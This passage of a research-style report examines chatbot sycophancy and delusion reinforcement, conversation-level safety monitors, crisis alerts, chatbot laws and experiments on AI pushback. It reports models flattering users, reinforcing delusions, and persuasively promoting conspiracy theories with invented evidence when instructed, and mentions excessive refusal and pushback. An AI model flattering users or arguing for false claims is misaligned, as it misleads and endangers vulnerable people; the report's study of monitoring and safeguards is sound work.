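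In the app, GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, reinforced fewer delusions and escalated less, but it still did all three to a substantial degree. Kirgis and colleagues also found that two conversations with nearly the same average score could develop very differently from turn to turn. One chatbot might start well and gradually give in, while another might begin by agreeing and then correct itself. The average would not show whether the chatbot was agreeing with the user by the end.

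When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A developer can change a model without changing its name, so outsiders may not know that an earlier result no longer applies. The researchers therefore argue that audits like theirs can be reliable only if companies disclose their updates.

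## Can safeguards follow a whole conversation?

Safeguards can follow a whole conversation, and OpenAI and Anthropic already run some that do. A system that reads forty messages can connect a harmless-looking request in the last message with a threat in the third. But most of these systems look for suicide, self-harm or violence, so they would probably miss a delusion or a month of flattery.

### How a monitor reads a long conversation

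The most thorough conversation-level monitor rereads the whole conversation after each new message, so the computation it needs grows quickly. A conversation of 100 messages with 200 tokens each has 20,000 tokens. Rereading it after every message means processing 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 1,010,000 tokens, about 50 times as many. A developer can reduce this computation by reusing earlier calculations, or by rereading only when a lightweight classifier flags something suspicious.

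A monitor can use less compute by scoring each message once and keeping a running total. It could catch 30 slightly flattering replies in a row, but it would miss a connection between two messages that both score zero. For example, a user might mention on Monday that they have given their dog away, and ask on Friday which bridges are highest. Together, these messages could indicate a risk of suicide.

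A monitor can also keep a short note of what mattered earlier and read it alongside each new message. This takes little compute, and the monitor can connect the dog with the bridges if Monday's note mentioned the dog.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge gradually within one conversation. OpenAI also introduced *safety summaries*, written notes that carry such signs over to later conversations.

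A model trained for safety reasoning writes each summary, a short factual note about earlier context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but does not give a number of days. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are not meant to personalise replies or serve as long-term memory. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and how long it should affect replies.

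Suppose a user writes on Monday that they want to hurt a former colleague. On Thursday, in a new conversation, they ask when the staff of a certain office usually go home. The question looks ordinary by itself. If ChatGPT has a note about Monday's message, it can withhold the details, try to calm the user and suggest a safer course.

OpenAI reports how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in tests built to imitate high-risk situations:

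| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The gains within one conversation probably come mostly from the training, since the model could already read that conversation's earlier messages. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most 67%, so ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of the self-harm tests before the update. If OpenAI means percentage points, ChatGPT failed at least half. The tests were deliberately hard, so ChatGPT probably failed less often in ordinary use.

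In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary can affect later conversations. For example, if it recorded a novelist's murder plot as a real intention, ChatGPT might become guarded about harmless questions. In everyday chats, however, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries.

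The system covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention delusions, flattery or dependence. A lack of classifiers doesn't explain the omission, since Adler used OpenAI's own tools to find constant agreement in the Brooks transcript.

For the user who found a code in the prime numbers, a useful note might say that they have not tested the code on new primes and plan to resign on Friday. The hard part is deciding which unusual theories deserve such a note. A note that repeats the delusion as fact could make the model less likely to suggest help, as may have happened with the summaries in Aquilina's tests.

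OpenAI also wants to use wider context against deliberate misuse. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* quotes the company's concern that attackers may coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

### Handing the conversation to another model

A monitor that finds signs of distress can pass the conversation to a model that handles distress better. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that does this in real time. The router originally sent sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI then switched to GPT-5 Instant for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, because GPT-5 Instant could respond faster.

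In December 2025, Anthropic tested whether newer Claude models could change course partway through a conversation. It took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared as feedback, and had the newer models continue them as if they had written the older models' replies. The newer models therefore inherited the whole history, including the older models' mistakes. A similar test used a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic.

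| Model | Appropriate reply to one clearly risky message | Appropriate over a simulated conversation about self-harm | Appropriate after an older model's replies about self-harm | Corrected course after possible sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | – | – | 37% |

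Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differed clearly in tests of longer conversations, though a test of single messages would have shown almost no difference between them. Of the tested models, Opus 4.5 was the best at recovering from bad replies about self-harm and the worst at recovering from sycophancy. A router that chose Opus 4.5 for self-harm conversations would therefore do better with another model for sycophantic ones.

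The sycophancy scores may understate performance because Anthropic did not select conversations specifically for inappropriate replies, so some may have needed no correction. The company still saw significant room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, though testers sometimes found the model's pushback excessive.

### Banners and alerts

When a classifier on Claude.ai detects possible suicidal thoughts, the site displays a banner with crisis helplines and the conversation continues. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude. Users can dismiss it for about two hours. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the banner can also appear for fiction centred on suicide, or when someone wants to help a person in distress.

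Independent tests suggest that such measures work best when the danger is obvious. Common Sense Media tested Claude in 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of leading AI models, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

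OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets a user nominate an adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the nominee has a week to accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send an alert. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.

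That target depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group that read disturbing ChatGPT messages could not keep up. This group may not be the one that reviews Trusted Contact cases, but both face the problem of scale.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also get alerts about possible self-harm. But Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas.

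### Breaks and ended conversations

A break reminder is triggered by elapsed time, so it can work without assessing what the user believes. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use. But time spent may be a poor predictor of harm. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. This correlation doesn't show that breaks are useless. Still, the prime-number user could reach the resignation letter in twenty minutes, well before any reminder. Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, could have received up to 100 reminders at three-hour intervals and dismissed them all.

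A chatbot can also end the conversation. Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in August 2025, as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude uses it as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user. Claude will not end a chat if someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. From November 12, 2026, the same tool also enforces a ban on sustained, needless cruelty to Claude. Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations.

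Ending a conversation might help with a delusional spiral, because a new conversation starts without the chatbot's earlier praise. But the user could paste their theory into it.

### Most flags for a rare problem are wrong

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania makes it possible to calculate how a monitor would perform. Suppose it watches a million users, catches 95% of those who show signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

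| | Shows signs | Doesn't show signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 989,307 | 989,342 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 665 of the 10,658 flags are right, a precision of about 6%. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%. Anthropic estimates that 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential for distorted beliefs. That is almost the same base rate, so a similar monitor for that problem would have similar precision.

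Wrong flags also accumulate. If the monitor had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each healthy user every week, and the errors were independent, about 41% of those users would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists, philosophy students and members of unusual religions.

A second check can remove many of these errors. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and only 5% of the wrong ones, about 632 correct flags and 500 wrong ones would remain, for a precision of 56%. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, but a story that misleads the first classifier may well mislead the second, so the real gain would be smaller.

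For 500 million weekly users, the first monitor alone would produce about 5.3 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, OpenAI would need about 11,000 full-time reviewers, or about 1,200 with the second check.

### The action matters as much as the flag

With about 15 wrong flags for every right one, an action is worthwhile only if it helps a person in trouble more than 15 times as much as it harms a person who is fine. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a gentle question about the evidence helps someone in trouble by 30 points and harms someone who is fine by 1. Blocking the chatbot helps by 50 and harms by 20, and alerting a relative helps by 200 and harms by 50.

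| Action | Net value if taken on every flag | Net value if taken only after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a gentle question | +10,000 | +18,000 |
| Block the chatbot | −167,000 | +22,000 |
| Alert a relative | −367,000 | +101,000 |

An alert does the most good when someone is in trouble, but it is the worst response to a flag that hasn't been checked. A developer could therefore make the model more careful after a first flag, and send alerts only for cases that pass a further check. Trusted Contact follows this order: it warns the user first and has a person review the case before it sends an alert.

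The estimate for blocking may be too high. The practitioners in Cha's study feared that a refusal could convince a child that nobody would help. If it did, blocking would have a negative value even when the flag was right.

Pushback can also serve as the second check. If the model asks how the user knows that their neighbours are sending signals through the lights, the user may explain that it is the plot of a film, or may describe three nights without sleep. Anthropic applies similar logic to its crisis banner, and says it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it. A user can dismiss an unneeded banner with one click, but a mistaken call to a relative could damage a relationship or make the user unwilling to talk.

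### Privacy

Monitoring a user across several conversations usually means storing information about their state of mind. A note that someone may be delusional is closer to a diagnosis than a note that they threatened suicide on Monday, which records what they wrote. With a precision of 6%, more than nine in ten notes about possible delusions would be about people who aren't delusional. That is a good reason to record observable facts, as OpenAI says it does, and to delete them soon.

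Companies also limit what they pass on. A Trusted Contact alert includes the general reason for concern but no chat details or transcripts. Parents can't see a teenager's conversations by default, although OpenAI may share what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. Anthropic doesn't send conversations to the helplines in its banner. These limits do more to keep the user's words private than to hide the crisis, because the recipient of an alert still learns that self-harm came up.

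A company can measure a problem without flagging individuals. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which summarizes the company's study of 1.5 million conversations, gives rates that can guide training but can't help any one user. A model that pushes back also needs no new record within a conversation, since it already reads the earlier messages to reply. OpenAI took this approach when it retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, and reports that replies falling short of its standards for sensitive conversations dropped by 65% to 80%.

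### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far written clearer duties for suicide and for children than for flattery. Three documents show the range:

| Document | Block or withhold | Monitor and report | Change how the chatbot or app behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (law) | Suicide and self-harm content for everyone, sexual images for known minors | Refer users to crisis services, and report the number of referrals each year | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and remind known minors to take breaks |
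| Letter from US attorneys general (request) | Outputs that encourage drug use, violence or self-harm in children | Log incidents, admit outside auditors and notify affected users | Test for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release |
| China's measures (regulation) | Content that encourages self-harm, and virtual partners for minors | Identify users in danger and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Avoid excessive catering to users, and remind them of the time |

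The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. To offer one, an operator must have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York passed similar provisions earlier in 2025.

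From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, without any personal information about users. The count will be hard to interpret because it can rise when more users are in crisis or when a company lowers its threshold for referral. On the figures above, an operator that referred everyone its monitor flagged would report 10,658 referrals for 665 people with signs of the problem. SB 243 does not require operators to limit flattery or challenge false beliefs.

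In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter (Attorneys General, 2025) asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to 16 changes, including recalling products whose dangerous outputs a company can't stop, keeping revenue goals out of safety decisions, and training the people who rate replies to recognise sycophancy.

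The letter creates no new legal duties, though the attorneys general warn that inadequate safeguards may violate existing state laws. Its definitions are very broad. A "delusional output" is any output that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. A wrong date for a battle would count, so a company that notified users of every such output would make the serious warnings easy to miss.

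China has gone furthest in regulating flattery itself. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, as reported by Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, includes these rules:

- Article 8 forbids catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and harms their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
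- Article 10 forbids providers to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 13 requires calming replies and encouragement to seek help when a user shows extreme emotion. If a user's life is in danger or they face a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated when a user shows signs of excessive dependence.

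Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* reports that the December 2025 draft would have triggered human intervention when a user was in distress. The final Article 13 still requires intervention, but doesn't specify that a person must take over the conversation. The Chinese rule gives users less control over who learns of a crisis than Trusted Contact, which they choose to join. Article 16 offers some protection by letting users delete their chat history and requiring providers to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal data.

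The measures that ban excessive catering apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude question-answering tools and work assistants that don't offer it, so a conversation like Brooks's, which centred on a mathematical theory, might not be covered. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures probably don't cover providers based abroad either. Fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms life or health. That is little for a large company, but regulators can also order the company to stop the service.

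Latham & Watkins suggests output filtering, content moderation and checks on training data as ways to comply with Article 8. These suit the ban on content that encourages suicide. To comply with the ban on excessive catering to users, a provider would need to train the model to disagree when it should, and regulators would need a way to tell whether it does.

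## Does pushback help users, and when does it do harm?

Pushback helps users most when it gives them evidence they did not have. In experiments, a few minutes of tailored argument from a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months. People who got critical advice about a quarrel were more willing to make peace than people who got flattery. But chatbots can argue for false claims just as persuasively, and users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The experiments tested ordinary volunteers, and delusions may not respond to evidence the way their beliefs did.

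### Can a chatbot talk someone out of a conspiracy theory?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked American volunteers to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of it, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

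Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. These effects are large, at 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Average belief among those who discussed their theory had not significantly recovered two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. For comparison, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of older methods, found only small effects from prompting people to think analytically.

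These figures come from the original analysis, which had errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described them. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect still lasted two months.

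Later experiments support the result. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to a chatbot reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong did, and the strongest believers changed most. Most of these experiments share researchers with the original study, but *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate European team, found a similar effect for conspiracy theories about health.

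### Evidence does most of the work

Pushback combines several things that might persuade people, such as facts, a patient tone and the apparent neutrality of a machine. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
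| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one, and it had little effect. In that version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead of evidence. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

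The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so it could have missed a loss of a few points from the debate format. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail. Still, the AI's efforts to build rapport had no measurable association with belief change, so a friendly tone doesn't seem to replace a good argument.

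In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. This makes it more plausible that Allan Brooks could escape his mathematical delusion after a second opinion from Gemini, though unlike these participants, he had been deluded for weeks.

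The source of the pushback seems to matter less than its content. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a person.

### Advice about a quarrel

Personal conflicts are a harder test of pushback because there may be no fact to correct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 2,405 people either flattering or critical advice about a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they felt in the right and how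 willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right (points) | Effect of flattery on willingness to repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice presented as from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

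Neither tone nor the supposed source of the advice made a significant difference to either outcome. The flattering chatbot in the live experiment also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This suggests that a chatbot could push back simply by asking the user how the other person would describe the quarrel.

Every participant got either flattering or critical advice, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the gap came from each. The benefit of pushback may be larger than the harm of flattery, which might explain why Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared an ordinary sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, did not find that it pushed people towards extremes.

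Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of whether someone is better off. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes. In the real ones, the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also did not check whether participants went on to apologise.

Participants preferred the flattering advice. In a preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the quality of the flattering advice 9% higher on average. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

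### Questions, delays and warnings

Developers can also build resistance into the interface around the model. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people complete short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six deliberately inconvenient ones. One of the six replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises. Another blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once.

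All six features made the tasks slower and more demanding, but they made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own. Effects on memory were mixed. The extra effort helped when it went into thinking about the task and got in the way when it went into managing the interface. Chen and Gero note that similar features in social media and wellbeing apps have often frustrated users.

The study is small and did not test whether friction corrects false beliefs. A chatbot that only asked questions would be weak at this, because it could not tell the prime-number user how many words to expect by chance. The results on conspiracy theories suggest that withholding such facts would remove most of the benefit.

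The evidence for warnings is stronger. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim. The interface warned some of them about manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages and explained how the tactics worked. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who received no warnings.

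In 12 interviews about an earlier version of the warnings, people noticed short labels under individual messages but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic, which they found overwhelming. The warnings added little when the manipulation was obvious. Everyone in the main experiment faced a manipulative chatbot, so it didn't measure how much a false warning would damage trust in an honest one. Most chatbots have no secret harmful aim, so most warnings could be false alarms.

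### The model may be wrong and the user right

An AI may argue as well for a false claim as for a true one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed the AI to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others. Three of the four experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

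| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two versions, people thought the AI's arguments were stronger when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. They evidently could not tell from the quality of an argument whether it was misleading.

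Telling the model to be accurate reduced the harm by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. But this instruction would not prevent false claims that the model cannot identify as false. Accurate claims can also mislead when they are presented selectively, as they did in Chandra's simulations.

The debunking experiments rarely tested what happens when the user is right. In the experiments after the 2024 study, an automated check classified 91% of participants' theories as false and only 2% as true. In the 2024 study, a fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, but well-known conspiracy theories are an easy subject because so much has been written about them. Wang and colleagues' work on false premises is less reassuring, since Gemini 3 Flash wrongly disputed nearly a quarter of true assumptions.

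The best reply to this objection is that a model can disagree in a way that lets the user correct it. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) propose that a system should communicate its limits, let users inspect and contest the basis of its answers, and recognise what users know. Suppose a nurse says that her hospital changed its dosing rules last month. The model should identify the guideline its answer relies on and treat her report as evidence, instead of repeating the old rule more firmly. The researchers have not yet turned these principles into a tested method.

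Mistaken beliefs can also be reversed. When a second conversation corrected the false claims made by the AI without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. In ordinary use, though, someone would first have to notice the mistake.

### Contradiction by habit

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should include a "devil's advocate" that exposes users to structured disagreement. The paper reports no test with users, but the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths gives some idea of what to expect. People found the rule more often with a chatbot that always contradicted their guesses than with default GPT-5.1, but only about half as often as with random examples. With roughly 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the contradicting chatbot and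 random examples only about once in 100 experiments.

The task also suited habitual contradiction unusually well, since most people's guesses were wrong. The result may have been poor because the contradicting chatbot chose its examples in response to the guess. If someone guesses "increases by two", the sequence 2-8-14 shows that guess is wrong but still fits "increasing even numbers", which is also too narrow. A random sequence such as 18-4-10 would rule out both.

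*Calibrated disagreement* means objecting more often when the user is more likely to be wrong. Suppose users bring 100 ideas to each of two chatbots, 70 of them right and 30 wrong. Each chatbot disputes 30 ideas, but one is calibrated and the other disputes right and wrong ideas at the same rate.

| Chatbot | Right ideas disputed | Wrong ideas disputed | Chance that a disputed idea is right | Chance that an accepted idea is right |
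|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 21 | 9 | 70% | 70% |
| Calibrated | 6 | 24 | 20% | 91% |

An objection from the fixed-rate chatbot carries no information, because the idea is 70% likely to be right whether or not the chatbot disputes it. Users who took its objections seriously would abandon more right ideas than wrong ones, and users who noticed the pattern would learn to ignore the objections. A test that only counted objections would give both chatbots the same score.

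A devil's advocate can still be useful if users know its role and judge its arguments on their merits. They can then use its disagreement to find points to check, without treating it as a verdict.

### Mistaking enthusiasm or grief for illness

A model that checks for delusions may treat healthy people as patients. For example, a widow might write that she still talks to her husband every evening, or an inventor might stay up late working on an unlikely idea. Advice to see a doctor could hurt the widow, and it would not help the inventor find out whether the idea works.

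The evidence for this harm is indirect. In Aquilina's tests, Llama-3.1-8B often mistook ordinary distress for delusion. But the users were simulated, so the tests can't show how a grieving person would react. Larger models may also be better at telling the difference.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by training the model to respond to a claim or decision without diagnosing the person. The number of words that appear by chance is as relevant to a healthy hobbyist as to someone who is becoming ill. If the widow makes no claim that needs checking, the model can ask about her husband.

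The conspiracy experiments offer some support for this approach. Replies with more evidence were associated with larger changes of mind, while replies that focused on feelings and on the harm done by conspiracy beliefs were not. The approach has limits, because when a user reports three nights without sleep, the model needs to bring up their health, whether or not their idea has merit.

### Does confronting a delusion entrench it?

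The experiments on conspiracy theories give little sign that contradicting a strong belief makes people hold it more firmly. Belief fell even among the most convinced participants, and presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 813 Hungarians in which rational arguments and ridicule of believers both reduced conspiracy beliefs. Expressing empathy with the people whom the theories target had no effect.

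However, ridicule in an online survey is very different from ridicule by a chatbot that someone has confided in for months. A conspiracy theory also differs from a clinical delusion. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked may be relying on a few bad arguments, which a model can answer, while someone who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts may treat the correction as part of the plot.

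*Delusion Is Not a Bug*, which draws on clinical psychiatry, proposes that a safe system should aim to protect "provisionality", the capacity to stay uncertain long enough to think, rather than to correct the user. It identifies the main danger as "premature coherence", in which a chatbot reinforces an interpretation before the person can examine it. On this view, agreeing with the user about the newscasters settles the question too early, and quickly offering another explanation might do the same. The indirect reply that OpenAI recommends for this user fits this approach.

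Other clinical advice is more direct. An OpenAI update made with clinicians' help includes a sample reply that flatly rejects a user's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Clinicians also disagreed often when rating the model's replies, so there may be no single style that most of them would endorse.

Batista and Griffiths's results give some support to leaving users uncertain. People who saw random examples lost the most confidence but found the rule most often. A successful conversation may therefore leave someone less sure than before, without persuading them of the model's view. The number puzzle had low stakes, though, and uncertainty could be painful for someone who is already frightened.

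Urgent decisions also limit how much a model can leave open. If a user plans to stop their medication tonight, the model should clearly advise them to speak to the prescriber first, even if it leaves open what caused their strange experiences. It should not build that advice on the delusion, as Gemini did with the fictional user Lee. Leaving a premise open is different from accepting it, but a user who wants agreement may not notice the difference. The case for provisionality rests on clinical and philosophical argument, and the approach still needs to be compared with gentle correction in a trial.

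### Users can leave for a more agreeable chatbot

Pushback can't help a user who has switched to another product. Participants in Cheng's study were more willing to return to the flattering AI, and participants in Costello's rated the AI as less adversarial when it supported a theory they already found partly credible. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to keep some flattery. Over-refusal also risks driving users away, since a user who gets no answer can try another product.

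There is weaker evidence that long arguments drive people away. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people (18) dropped out of the full debunking conversation, compared with 2.4% (5) of those who discussed an unrelated topic and 0.8% (3) of those who got a single debunking message. These numbers are small, but participants were paid to stay, while an ordinary user would lose no money by leaving.

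The same experiments suggest a way to reduce this risk. Halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken the debunking, and a single message achieved most of the effect. A model could give its evidence once, answer any questions, and then help with the task where that is safe. For the prime-number user, it might put a short paragraph about chance above the resignation letter. In a long conversation, though, a single objection could get lost among many agreeable replies.

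Restraint also can't remove the commercial incentive to flatter users. Cheng and colleagues argue that external rules or other accountability may be necessary, because a company that is alone in reducing flattery could lose users to its competitors. In their live experiment, the preference for flattery was modest, about half a point on a seven-point quality scale, so a company might make up for reducing it by being more useful in other ways.

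### Steering the views of very many people

A popular chatbot may correct millions of people in the same way, so its pushback can have a much larger effect than a friend's. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of believers crossed the midpoint after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If that rate held for a million believers, about 216,000 more of them would change sides. That would be welcome if the theory were false, but alarming if the model were wrong or its owner had an agenda.

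In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told four newer models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against it in most cases, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists this misuse, but the safeguards in the other three models did not prevent it.

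After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour changed what people would post much less, even when they changed private beliefs. That caution may limit how far a misleading chatbot's claims spread, but private beliefs can still affect how people vote or whether they get vaccinated.

Removing pushback wouldn't stop a developer's model from influencing people on a large scale, because flattery also does this. Flattery reinforces what people already think, including opposing errors on both sides of a dispute. But pushback from one model moves everyone who disagrees with it towards the same view, so a single mistake could spread widely.

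The strongest defence is to limit firm pushback to factual claims with good evidence, and to set out competing considerations when people disagree about values. OpenAI's Model Spec takes this approach when it tells models not to steer users with an agenda. The boundary will sometimes be hard to draw. Whether fraud decided the 2020 US election is a factual question with a well-supported answer, but many people regard any answer as partisan. If a company published its rules for when a model should disagree, outsiders could at least see how it separates the two kinds of question.

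### What the experiments have not tested

None of these experiments specifically recruited people with delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts. The volunteers in the conspiracy studies held strong beliefs, but the model they talked to had never praised those beliefs. When a chatbot that has been reinforcing a user's delusions starts to disagree, the user can point out that it agreed before.

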